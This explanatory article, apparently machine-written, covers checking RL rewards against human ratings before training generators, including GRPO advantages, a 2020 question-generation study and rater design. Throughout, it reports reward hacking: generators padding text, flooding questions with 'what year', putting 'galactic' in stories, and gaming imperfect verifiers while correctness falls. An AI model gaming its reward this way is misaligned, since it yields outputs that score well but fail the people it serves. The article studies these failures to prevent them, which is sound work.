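# Checking a reward against human ratings before training a generator on it

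## What does it mean to check a reward, and why do it before training?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it on generators (models that write text, draw images or build web pages) because most such tasks have no single right output to copy, though people can usually tell a better output from a worse one. The algorithm raises the reward whether or not higher-scoring outputs are better, so training improves the outputs only if the reward rises with quality as people judge it. Otherwise, training yields outputs that score well but that nobody wants. Checking a reward means comparing it with human ratings of the same outputs to find out which result to expect.

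### How a reward steers a generator

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common training algorithm. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard part of refining language models after their initial training on text. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts over 200 papers, most of them since mid-2025, on a version adapted to images, video, speech and 3D models.

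At each step the generator produces a group of outputs for the same prompt: 64 per question in DeepSeekMath, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model. The reward scores every output in the group. GRPO then computes an advantage for each one, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

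For example, four outputs with rewards of 0.22, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.78 have a mean reward of 0.50. The squared distances from the mean average 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.20.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | −0.28 | −1.4 |
| B | 0.46 | −0.04 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.54 | +0.04 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.78 | +0.28 | +1.4 |

The update makes C and D more likely and A and B less likely, and D carries seven times the weight of C. GRPO also caps how far a single update can push the probability of an output, and it penalises the generator for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Neither constraint depends on whether the reward is right. If D is a padded, repetitive text that readers would put last of the four, its advantage is still +1.4, so the generator learns to pad.

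Adding 10 to all four rewards, or doubling them, doesn't change the advantages. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an output's advantage depends only on how it compares with the other outputs for the same prompt. So a reward can separate easy prompts from hard ones and still be useless for training if it can't correctly rank several answers to the same prompt.

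The division also removes the effect of how large the gaps between rewards are. If the gaps were a hundred times smaller, with rewards of 0.4972, 0.4996, 0.5004 and 0.5028, the advantages would still be −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4. Differences that may be pure noise would then steer the generator as strongly as real ones. Some developers, including Baldo and colleagues, leave the division out. According to Lambert's textbook, a drawback of doing so is that questions the generator almost always gets wrong count for less, even though the rare correct answer may be just what it should learn from.

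### Where rewards come from

A reward can be hand-built, as a formula or a set of rules, or learned, as the output of a trained model. DeepSeek-R1's training used both kinds. For mathematics and programming, rule-based checks compared the final answer with a known solution or ran the code against test cases, and another rule rewarded correct formatting. To stop the model from mixing Chinese and English in its reasoning, the developers added the proportion of words in the target language to the reward. For general requests, where a good answer can't be identified by rules, they trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

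A reward model of the usual kind learns from pairs of outputs in which one beat the other. Lambert gives the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that output i beats output j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of i − score of j))

If two outputs have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, it has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities best fit the recorded preferences. The trained model reflects the preferences of whoever labeled the pairs, so the choice of labeler matters. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled DeepSeek's 66,000 helpfulness pairs, comparing each pair four times. Developers can also skip this training and prompt a language model to grade outputs, which makes it a judge.

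Either kind of reward, learned or hand-built, only stands in for quality. Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives". The gap is easier to overlook with hand-built rewards, because a rule such as "the answer passed" looks so much like the goal. DeepSeek's developers kept learned rewards out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. But automatic verifiers can be exploited too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small GRPO experiment with an imperfect verifier, in which the share of outputs that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both trends appeared in all five repetitions. Before training began, 56% of the outputs that the verifier accepted were already wrong, and anyone who had marked a sample of them by hand would have found that out.

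### The agreement check

The check needs a set of outputs, preferably several for each prompt. People rate each one on a scale, say from 1 to 5, without seeing its reward. The developers compute the reward for the same outputs, sort them by rating, and see whether the reward rises from each rating level to the next. The reward doesn't have to match the ratings in absolute value, since GRPO discards absolute values. A reward that rises across the whole scale passes. One that stays flat carries no information about quality, and one that rises from 1 to 3 and then levels off can train a generator to avoid bad outputs but not to produce excellent ones. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, recommended an initial test of this kind after they had trained on three rewards and only then found out which of them agreed with people.

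*CogEvol* (2026) describes a generator of interactive learning pages whose reward is both the training signal and the benchmark score. The developers therefore held that the reward's agreement with human judgement "must be verified", and they compared the reward with human ratings on 128 pages.

### Why do it first

Once training starts, the most visible number is the reward, which rises because the algorithm is designed to increase it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers usually watch two curves, the reward and the generator's distance from its starting point, and that both can look healthy while quality falls. The paper adds that only a separate evaluation reveals the fall, and that many teams run one only at the end or not at all.

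A reward can keep rising during training while the quality of the output falls. Baldo and colleagues trained one model to write replies as a clinical counsellor and another to write short stories, each on a reward model fitted to human preferences, and used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. Both rewards climbed steadily, but the counselling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end, and the story score from 58.9 to 54.8. About 60% of the counsellor's replies came to open with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. DeepSeek's developers saw the same divergence. When they trained on their helpfulness reward, it rose while performance on programming contests fell, and they limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Liu and colleagues describe image generators that gain reward while their pictures get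 worse.

These cases support the claim that a rising reward curve doesn't prove the generator is improving, but they don't show that a check before training would have caught every failure. Such a check can catch a reward that is wrong from the start. However, a reward can agree with people on the generator's current outputs and disagree with them later, once training has led to new kinds of output. This is over-optimisation, and it needs to be monitored during the run.

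The second reason is that checking first can save time and money. Three people who each rate 300 outputs at a minute apiece spend fifteen hours in total. DeepSeek reported that the main reinforcement-learning run for its R1-Zero reasoning model took 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at early-2025 rental prices. Few projects are that large, and for a small generator the saving in computing may be slight. But even the modest runs of Baldo and colleagues, at 200 steps of 512 outputs, meant generating and scoring about 100,000 outputs. Training first doesn't remove the need for human ratings either, because somebody still has to judge the trained generator. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human rating throughout training "computationally and logistically infeasible", and instead uses hand-marked responses from 24 evaluation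 steps to validate an automatic judge that rated the rest.

Ratings collected before training can also be reused to test many rewards, since only the new scores have to be computed. Each new training run, by contrast, produces outputs that nobody has rated. CogEvol used its agreement measure in this way to choose among candidate prompts for the judge.

Checking a hand-built reward may take only a few minutes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A driver who completes nine trips safely and crashes on the tenth averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the score for staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. Asking someone to rank four kinds of driving exposes the fault without any training.

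The third reason is that a fault is easier to locate before training. Many rewards are sums of parts, and training on the sum mixes their effects. If the outputs get worse, the cause could be any of the parts, the weights between them, or the training settings. Finding the cause by experiment takes at least one more training run per part, whereas a check can compare the parts separately. *EgoForge* (2026), on a model that generates first-person video, compares each component of its reward with the human rating for the same aspect of the video, and the total with the overall rating. The total had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the overall rating (1 would mean identical order). That is high, but a good total can hide one weak component behind several strong ones. Xie and colleagues likewise traced most of their trouble to one of their three rewards, which scored whether a question could be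 answered.

### Training first and inspecting the result

People usually check a reward only after training on it. They write a reward, train on it, look at what comes out, change the reward, and train again. Muslimani and colleagues call this the rollout method. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that in all eight publications whose authors described how they chose their reward, they had adjusted it by trial and error until the trained system behaved acceptably. Language models now automate this process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers 14 published methods. In most of them, a model proposes rewards as short programs, simulated robots are trained on them, and the programs are revised based on the results.

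A strong argument for judging a reward by training on it is that a reward is meant to produce a good generator, and only training shows whether it does. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) accept this as the ultimate test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, even though they propose a cheaper substitute. Training can also reveal problems that comparing the reward with ratings on a fixed set of outputs cannot, such as a reward that differs too little between outputs to learn from, or a loophole nobody had thought of. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the automatic screening for faults, but after a million steps of training on each, the arm trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time and the arm trained on the worst never succeeded.

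The same example shows the expense, since seven of the eight runs served only to eliminate a candidate. Frick and colleagues call the full procedure for language models prohibitively expensive and slow, because it means training a new model for every reward and then collecting human preferences on each. Muslimani and colleagues also warn that a designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm behaves well in one setting may end up with a reward fitted to that algorithm and setting. Its weights then compensate for quirks of the learning process, and the reward may fail when someone changes the algorithm or the environment. An agreement check involves no training algorithm, so it can't overfit to one, although it depends on which outputs people rated.

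An inspection is also only as reliable as the inspector, so if another automatic score does the inspecting, that score needs checking too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors watched recordings of the trained robots. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural; some flailed as they moved. The authors then wrote a controller by hand that hopped facing backwards, and it scored about as well. Two raters make a very small panel, but that is enough to see that a hopping robot should not score highly for walking.

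The two approaches can be combined, and some automated methods already do this. One, called CARD, keeps recordings of earlier attempts and, before training on a new reward, tests whether it ranks the successes above the failures. This is an agreement check that uses success and failure instead of a rating scale. Muslimani and colleagues tested whether information about agreement helps people choose rewards. They gave 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for a small simulated task, with or without a number for how well each reward's ordering of behaviours matched a human's. With the number, the practitioners' success rate at picking rewards that trained well went up by 41%, and 82% of them preferred having it. With only 11 people and one toy task, the study can't show how large the gain would be for a text or image generator, where the outputs are more varied and people disagree more about which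 is best.

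## What happened when three rewards for writing questions were trained on first and checked later?

In 2020 Xie and colleagues trained a question-writing model on three rewards, one each for fluency, relevance and answerability. All three rewards went up. Human ratings of the resulting questions showed that training on relevance had improved them, training on fluency had made little difference, and training on answerability had made them clearly worse. The researchers then plotted each reward against the ratings and found that only the relevance reward rose with them, so they advised making this comparison before training.

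The generator read a passage from Wikipedia and wrote a question that the passage answers. Such questions can be used to quiz students or train question-answering systems. The passages came from HotpotQA, a collection of about 100,000 human-written questions, most of which need facts from more than one part of the text. The starting generator, a small neural network by today's standards, had learned by imitating those questions. Each passage comes with only one example question, although many others would be just as good, so the researchers then trained the generator further with reinforcement learning.

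### The three rewards

The fluency reward came from a language model that estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it. The usual summary of these estimates is perplexity, which is low when the words are easy to predict. The reward was perplexity with a minus sign, where T is the number of words:

fluency reward = −exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(word | earlier words))

If the language model gives every word a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10 and the reward is −10. If each probability is 1/5, the reward is −5.

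For relevance, the researchers adapted BERT, a pretrained language model, into a classifier that estimates the probability P that a question belongs with its passage. Its positive examples were the human-written questions. Its negative examples were a question taken from another passage, a question with one name replaced by a name that the passage never mentions, and a question with one name replaced by another from the same passage, which often produces nonsense such as a book writing its author. The reward was a stretched version of the probability:

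relevance reward = −log(1 − P + ε)

The small constant ε only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, 0.9 gives 2.30 and 0.99 gives 4.61. The researchers stretched the scale this way because the generator mostly produced poor questions during training, and they wanted the rarer good ones to count for more.

The answerability reward used SpanBERT, a question-answering model that marks where in the passage an answer starts and ends. For every word, it gives one probability that the answer starts there and another that it ends there. The reward took the best-scoring stretch of text, up to a maximum length:

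confidence = largest value of √(P(start) × P(end))

answerability reward = −log(1 − confidence + ε)

With a start probability of 0.9 and an end probability of 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 and the reward is 0.92. The reward measures how confident the model is in some answer, without comparing that answer to the correct one. This relies on the assumption that the model will be confident when the passage answers the question.

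Xie and colleagues compared each reward with a fixed number, where GRPO would use the group's mean. The number was −10 for fluency and log 2 (about 0.69) for relevance and answerability, which corresponds to a probability or confidence of 0.5. Training made questions that scored above the number more likely and questions that scored below it less likely. The generator also kept imitating human questions throughout training, which held it closer to normal language.

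The models behind the rewards looked sound on their own tests. The relevance classifier had an F1 score of 91.16 out of 100, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The question-answering model had an F1 score of 83.44, based on how many words its answers shared with the correct ones, and 70.60% of its answers matched exactly.

### What people thought of the questions

The researchers drew 200 test passages at random and collected a question for each passage from each of five generators: the starting one, three trained on a single reward each, and one trained on all three rewards. Three of six workers rated each question without knowing which generator had written it.

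The workers filled in a questionnaire instead of giving scores directly. They marked whether the question was readable, which errors it contained, whether the passage answered it, and if not, why not. An unreadable question got the lowest fluency score and no other scores. For readable questions, the number of errors determined the fluency score.

| Reward trained on | Rise in that reward | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) | Unreadable |
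|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 11.8% |
| Fluency | +1.48 | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 | 10.7% |
| Relevance | +0.61 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 4.4% |
| Answerability | +0.21 | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 11.0% |
| All three | +1.57, +0.61, +0.49 | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 10.0% |

Training on the answerability reward raised that reward by 0.21 but lowered human ratings of answerability from 0.67 to 0.46. With at most 200 questions per generator, the sampling error on the difference between two such scores is about 0.05, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop.

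The gain from training on relevance is less certain, because the rise in answerability from 0.67 to 0.70 is well within sampling error. However, those averages leave out unreadable questions, which training on relevance reduced by more than half. If unreadable questions count as unanswerable, training on relevance raises the share of good questions from about 59% to 67%, while training on answerability lowers it to about 41%.

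BLEU, an automatic score that counts the word sequences a question shares with the human-written one, rose under every reward. The four-word version went from 13.46 for the starting generator to 13.95 with the answerability reward and 15.41 with all three rewards, the highest of any combination. Xie and colleagues therefore used the generator trained on all three as their best model in comparisons with earlier systems. But people rated it below the starting generator on both relevance and answerability. Part of the BLEU gain came from shorter questions, which were 1.13 times as long as the human ones, compared with 1.44 times for the starting generator's.

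### What the plots showed

The researchers drew violin plots to find out why one reward had helped and another had hurt. These plots show the rewards at each rating level as a column that is widest at the most common rewards. The researchers marked the lowest, median and highest reward in each column.

For relevance, both the median and the highest reward rose with the human rating. The fluency reward barely rose. The median answerability reward was low whether or not people found the questions answerable. In slides for a talk on the work, Xie and colleagues graded the agreement as good for relevance, "normal" for fluency and bad for answerability.

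The relevance reward also correlated strongly with the human ratings for fluency and answerability, which would explain why training on it seemed to help with all three. The human relevance ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the fluency ratings and 0.67 with the answerability ratings. Part of the 0.67 comes from the questionnaire. Xie and colleagues say they derived the relevance score from workers' answers about whether the passage answered the question and why it didn't, so the two ratings overlap by design.

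### Why the answerability reward failed

Training the generator on answerability raised the share of its questions containing "what year" from 11.2% to 45.0%. Many of the human-written questions in HotpotQA ask for dates, and Xie and colleagues concluded that the question-answering model had come to treat such questions as easy to answer. The model's confidence could be high even when the question made no sense. For example, "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?", written for a passage about a book, earned a high reward.

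The reward could also be too low for a good question. One passage stated that John Stoltenberg had edited *AARP The Magazine* and that the American Association of Retired People publishes it. A question asking which organisation published the magazine that Stoltenberg had edited got a low reward, though the passage contains the answer. The question takes two steps to answer, and the question-answering model was weak at two-step questions. The reward therefore discouraged the kind of question the project was meant to produce.

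The F1 score of 83.44 had not shown this because it measures how well the model answers human-written questions that have an answer. As a reward, the model had to separate answerable from unanswerable questions among machine-written ones, which were often clumsy. A model that answers questions well can still be poor at this. The relevance classifier's test was closer to its actual use because some of the negative examples contained names missing from the passage, a major source of error in the generator's own questions.

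The fluency reward had a simpler weakness. It was high for "Dan Smith was born in what year? Dan Smith" but low for the same question about Kenji Mizoguchi, which also repeated the name at the end. The language model gave the rarer name a lower probability, and this affected the reward more than the repetition did. Even the relevance reward made mistakes. It was high for a question about the birth year of the singer of "Sk8er Boi", although the passage doesn't give that year.

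### An earlier warning

Hosking and Riedel (2019) had found before Xie and colleagues that such rewards could mislead. *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* tested several rewards that others had assumed were good stand-ins for question quality. The generator received a passage and an answer within it, and had to write the matching question. One reward was again negative perplexity. Another was the F1 score of a question-answering system, which, unlike Xie and colleagues' answerability reward, depended on the correct answer. A third came from a discriminator, a model trained to tell generated questions from human ones.

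Training on the first two rewards together raised the question-answering score by 2.0 points and lowered perplexity by 16.3, so both improved. Three workers then rated 300 questions from 1 to 5. Average fluency had fallen from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75. When the discriminator was added and kept learning during training, fluency was 2.89 and relevance was 2.82. Human-written questions scored 4.67 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance.

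The outputs show how the generators got their rewards. For a passage on the founders of the United Methodist Church, the generator trained only on the question-answering score wrote "who in anglicans ?", which is barely a question but points to where the answer is. That generator's perplexity had worsened by 226. The generator trained only on perplexity kept repeating a stock phrase about the writings of the church's founders.

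Hosking and Riedel also compared rewards with human ratings after training. The correlation was 0.439 between the question-answering score and relevance, and 0.355 between the language-model score and fluency. Relying on a single correlation would have been risky here, because the scores mainly separated the worst questions from the rest and did little to distinguish the better ones from each other. The researchers suggested using the scores to filter or re-rank questions rather than as training rewards.

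Others also knew about the loophole in the question-answering reward. Zhang and Bansal (2019), in *Addressing Semantic Drift in Question Generation for Semi-Supervised Question Answering*, rewarded their generator according to the probability that a question-answering model would give the known correct answer. They warned that a generator could exploit this reward by copying words from in or around the answer. As precautions, they gave the reward a lower weight and alternated it with a second one, for questions that paraphrased the human-written one. In 300 comparisons, people preferred the trained generator 160 times and the untrained one 131 times, with 9 ties. That lead is small enough to be due to chance, but the questions hadn't collapsed.

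### Would an early check have caught it?

Xie and colleagues concluded that rewards which agree with human ratings tend to improve questions, and that testing for this agreement first is therefore a better guide than BLEU. The advice is sensible, but their study supports it less firmly than it may seem, mainly because they plotted the agreement after training on the rewards.

Four of the five generators whose questions went to the raters had already trained on at least one of the rewards, and two had trained on answerability. A generator trained on a faulty reward produces many outputs that the reward scores differently from people, so including them makes the reward look worse than it would have before training. At the rates reported, 200 questions from the starting generator would include about 22 that ask "what year", compared with 90 from the generator trained on answerability. An early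 check would therefore have had far fewer examples of this problem. It might still have revealed the low rewards for two-step questions, since that weakness existed before any training. Plotting only the starting generator's 200 questions would have tested the recommendation more fairly.

The only three rewards tested ranked in the same order on agreement with human ratings as on training results (relevance, then fluency, then answerability), but two rankings of three items match by chance one time in six. The researchers also already knew the results when they judged the plots, which could have influenced their reading of "not obvious".

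The plot for relevance, where the reward succeeded, includes few questions from the lower two rating levels. Average relevance ratings ran from 2.63 to 2.83 on a scale with a maximum of 3, so around three-quarters of the ratings or more must have been 3s. The median rises across the three levels, which is encouraging given the limited data, but the plot can't show whether the reward separates good questions from excellent ones.

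Xie and colleagues did not run the early test they recommended, which would have meant predicting which new rewards would help, based on their agreement with human ratings, and then training on them. Both the ratings and the count of "what year" questions show clearly that the answerability reward did harm. It is a reasonable guess that a check before training could have predicted this.

### The same rewards on other passages

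A year later, Zhu and Hauff built their own versions of the three rewards and compared them with several others in *Evaluating BERT-based Rewards for Question Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used the same generator and training settings for each reward, with data from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. Three computer science students rated questions for 100 passages without knowing which generator had written them.

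One of the other rewards, based on Zhang and Bansal's, also measured answerability but used the correct answer. It multiplied the probabilities that the question-answering model gave to the answer's correct start and end points. The table compares it with the three rewards from Xie and colleagues. The second column shows the correlation between each reward and the human answerability rating.

| Reward trained on | Correlation | Syntax (1–3) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
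|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.49 | 2.32 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 0.01 | 2.47 | 2.18 | 0.63 |
| Relevance | −0.12 | 2.39 | 2.19 | 0.61 |
| Answerability, from confidence | 0.11 | 2.41 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Answerability, from the correct answer | 0.03 | 2.50 | 2.39 | 0.72 |

The relevance reward, which was the best of the three in 2020, now lowered every rating. This fits the case for checking, because the reward correlated negatively with all three ratings here, and a developer who had seen that would have dropped it. The other rows fit less well. The confidence reward agreed with people better than any other that Zhu and Hauff tried, but training on it brought no improvement. The reward based on the correct answer barely correlated with the ratings but did best, although with only 100 passages, its 0.05 lead in answerability over the untrained generator could be due to chance.

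The highest correlation in the study was 0.11, so none of these rewards would have passed a check, and the study can't show what happens when a generator trains on a reward that does agree with people. It does show that a good result may not transfer. The relevance rewards in the two studies had nearly the same design, but differences in the passages, the generators and some of the negative examples were enough to turn a helpful reward into a harmful one. A developer who reuses a published reward for a new task has to check it again on that task's outputs.

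A component's accuracy again did not predict how well it would work as a reward. Zhu and Hauff's most accurate classifier, with an F1 score of 98.30, was a relevance model that also saw the correct answer and the human-written question. Training the generator on it lowered the scores for syntax to 2.40, relevance to 2.22 and answerability to 0.63.

Xie and colleagues expected the answerability reward to become useful as question-answering models improved. With better models, the reward should at least stop penalising two-step questions, but a reward based on confidence alone would still not measure whether the answer was right. Zhu (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Towards Robust Automatic Question Generation For Learning* includes the SQuAD comparison, lists the use of a single dataset as one limitation and suggests that large language models may be better judges of varied questions.

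Later work has moved that way. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a system that writes questions about research papers, trains on a reward model meant to reflect human preferences. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still grades questions on fluency, relevance and answerability, but uses a language model as the judge. Its generated questions score below human-written ones on answerability. To justify using this judge, the paper cites earlier studies, one with over 80% agreement between language models and people and another with a correlation of 0.7. Those figures describe other sets of outputs, and the relevance reward's reversal between HotpotQA and SQuAD is a good reason not to assume they apply here.

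## Which outputs should people rate, and how?

The result of an agreement check depends on its rated sample, the outputs that have both a human rating and a reward. The same reward can look useful or useless depending on which outputs the developers pick, who rates them and what question the raters answer.

### Choosing the outputs

Most of the outputs people rate should be drawn at random from the generator that the developers are about to train, using the prompts and settings planned for training. Outputs from other generators can mislead, as happened with Xie and colleagues' mixture of trained and untrained generators. People should rate several outputs for each prompt, because GRPO only compares outputs for the same prompt.

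Several outputs for the same prompt may be nearly identical. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a measure that gave randomly paired responses 0.1 to 0.2. Developers should therefore read the outputs for a few prompts before paying raters. If the outputs hardly differ, the budget is better spent on more prompts than on more outputs per prompt.

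Developers should check the reward on outputs and ratings that they did not use to build it. A reward model trained on the same outputs and ratings could reproduce the ratings without being able to judge anything new. A milder version of this problem arises when developers try several prompts for a judge, or several weights for a hand-built reward, and keep whichever agrees best with the ratings. That agreement is partly luck, so they should measure the final agreement on rated outputs that they set aside beforehand.

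Raters shouldn't see the reward, since a displayed score can bias their ratings towards it. They should also see the outputs in random order. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters comparing two responses preferred the second in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second response may have been better more often, or raters may have favoured whichever they read last. Random order would have helped distinguish these explanations.

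### Why a narrow sample hides agreement

If nearly all the outputs are good, the correlation between reward and rating can be low even though the reward is sound. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, a university sees later grades only for the applicants it admitted, who all did well in the entrance exam, so the exam seems to predict little. The psychologist Cyril Burt was already calling this a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century ago, according to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*.

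The size of the effect depends on u, the standard deviation in the narrow sample divided by the standard deviation in the full range:

restricted correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the full correlation r is 0.80 and the sample has half the usual spread, the correlation falls to 0.40 / √0.52, or about 0.55. *Beyond Correlation* (Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines, 2024) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated points that have a correlation of 0.80, split into three equal groups from low to high. For normally distributed scores, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.58 within the top or bottom third and 0.31 within the middle third.

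To avoid this, the sample should cover every rating level. If random draws include few poor outputs, an earlier or smaller version of the generator can supply some, and a stronger model or a person can supply excellent ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, used existing human scores to spread its sample of 977 essays across the range. New outputs have no scores, but one developer can sort them roughly into levels before rating starts.

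Adding poor outputs can also make a reward look better than it is, because almost any reward scores competent text above gibberish. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) warns that a high correlation often reflects only large gaps in quality. It gives the example of ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary and has a correlation near 0 with human judgement among systems whose scores are close.

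Outputs drawn at random from the generator may vary much less in quality than the whole sample does. Developers should therefore compute the correlation between the reward and the human ratings twice, once for the whole sample and once for the random draws alone. If the results are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward separates bad outputs from good ones but will do little to help the generator improve from its present level.

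### Adding outputs with very high rewards

A random sample contains few of the high-reward outputs that training will make more common. Developers can include more by generating, say, 64 extra outputs for each prompt and adding the one with the highest reward to the sample. A fault that appears once in many thousands of outputs will probably still be missing from the sample.

The results for these outputs belong in a separate report, because picking outputs by reward favours those whose reward overstates their quality. If reward and quality have a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.5, an output whose reward is 3 standard deviations above average has an expected quality only 1.5 standard deviations above average. Mixing these outputs with the rest also distorts the overall correlation. The wider spread of rewards tends to raise the correlation, while any bad outputs among the high-reward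 ones lower it. A more informative test is whether people rate the high-reward outputs above the random draws for the same prompts.

A more systematic method is to sort all the outputs into bands by reward and rate a set number from each. Developers can then estimate the average rating for ordinary outputs by weighting the ratings so that each band counts in proportion to its share of the outputs. If the top band holds 10% of the outputs but receives 50% of the ratings, each of its ratings gets a weight of 0.2. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tests designs of this kind and measures the benefit of choosing items by score separately from the benefit of using the scores in the final estimate.

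### What to ask the raters

Each quality needs its own question. If the only question is how good an output is, one rater may be thinking of accuracy and another of style. Wang and colleagues' raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, on five levels each. Separate questions also let developers compare each part of a reward with the matching rating. The ratings may still be correlated, because a rater who likes an output tends to score it higher on every question, a tendency that *LLM Judges as Raters* calls halo.

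Every level of the rating scale should have a description, so that raters don't invent their own standards. For a web page that teaches a topic, level 1 could mean that the page doesn't load, level 3 that it works but would confuse a student in places, and level 5 that a teacher could use it unchanged.

Alternatively, raters can answer factual questions from which the developers calculate the level, as Xie and colleagues did. Professional translators use a similar system, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which they mark each error as minor or major and a formula turns the marks into a score. The marks show why an output scored badly, but they still involve judgement. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) suspect that translators' scores differed mainly because they disagreed about whether errors were minor or major.

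Yes-or-no ratings are quick, but they can't show whether the reward stops rising among the better outputs. They also discard information, since splitting a normally distributed quality at its median multiplies its correlation with any other variable by about 0.80.

Five levels are better only if raters can use them consistently. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a hate-speech survey in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments by answering ten questions, nine of them with five possible answers. Answers to some questions didn't progress sensibly from low to high, and the version of the data used for scoring reduces four of the nine to two levels. In one pilot for another task, over 85% of five-point ratings were at the extremes. Even a scale that works can miss differences between responses. Wang and colleagues' raters consistently preferred one of two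 responses in 45.5% of cases where they had given both the same helpfulness score.

A reasonable approach is to start with five rating levels, each with a description, test them on a few dozen outputs, and merge any that raters don't use or can't tell apart.

### Strict and lenient raters

Some raters give lower scores than others for the same work, a tendency known as severity. If a strict rater scores the outputs for one prompt and a lenient rater scores those for another, the second prompt's outputs will seem better even if they aren't. But if each rater scores all the outputs for a prompt, strictness lowers those scores by roughly the same amount, which leaves the order of that prompt's outputs unchanged.

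Riley and colleagues tested ways of assigning outputs to raters and adjusting their scores. They repeatedly drew simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages and checked whether the translation systems' rankings stayed consistent. They strongly recommend giving all outputs for the same input to the same rater. They also recommend equal workloads and, less firmly, rescaling each rater's scores to the same mean and spread, which is fair only if the raters saw outputs of similar quality.

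When a large pool of raters shares the work, developers can estimate severity with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing. Applied to quality ratings, the version that Sachdeva and Boudol use is:

log(P(level k) / P(level k − 1)) = quality of the output − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for level k

If the quality is 1 and the other terms are 0, the odds of the higher of the two levels are e to 1, so a rater choosing between them picks the higher one 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 picks it 50% of the time. Fitting the model to all the ratings at once gives each output a quality score adjusted for who rated it, provided that the sets of outputs they rated overlap enough to link the raters.

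Sachdeva and Boudol used the method to compare nine language models with the human raters. All nine models labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. Scores based on the models' ratings still put the comments in a similar order to scores based on people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Raters can therefore differ in severity and still produce similar rankings, but mixing model and human ratings without adjusting for severity could distort the ranking.

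The model can also show that a rating scale is bad even when raters agree. The nine language models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence, but the thresholds between their answer levels were out of order.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Raters also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with strictness, such as lapses of attention or differences in taste. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between outputs. If one rater's reliability is 0.5, half of the variation is noise. Averaging several raters cancels some of it, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

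reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. For three raters at 0.5, the result is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

Noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the reward)

Even a perfect reward with no noise of its own therefore can't be expected to reach a correlation of 1 with noisy ratings.

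| Raters per output | Reliability of the average | Expected correlation for a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
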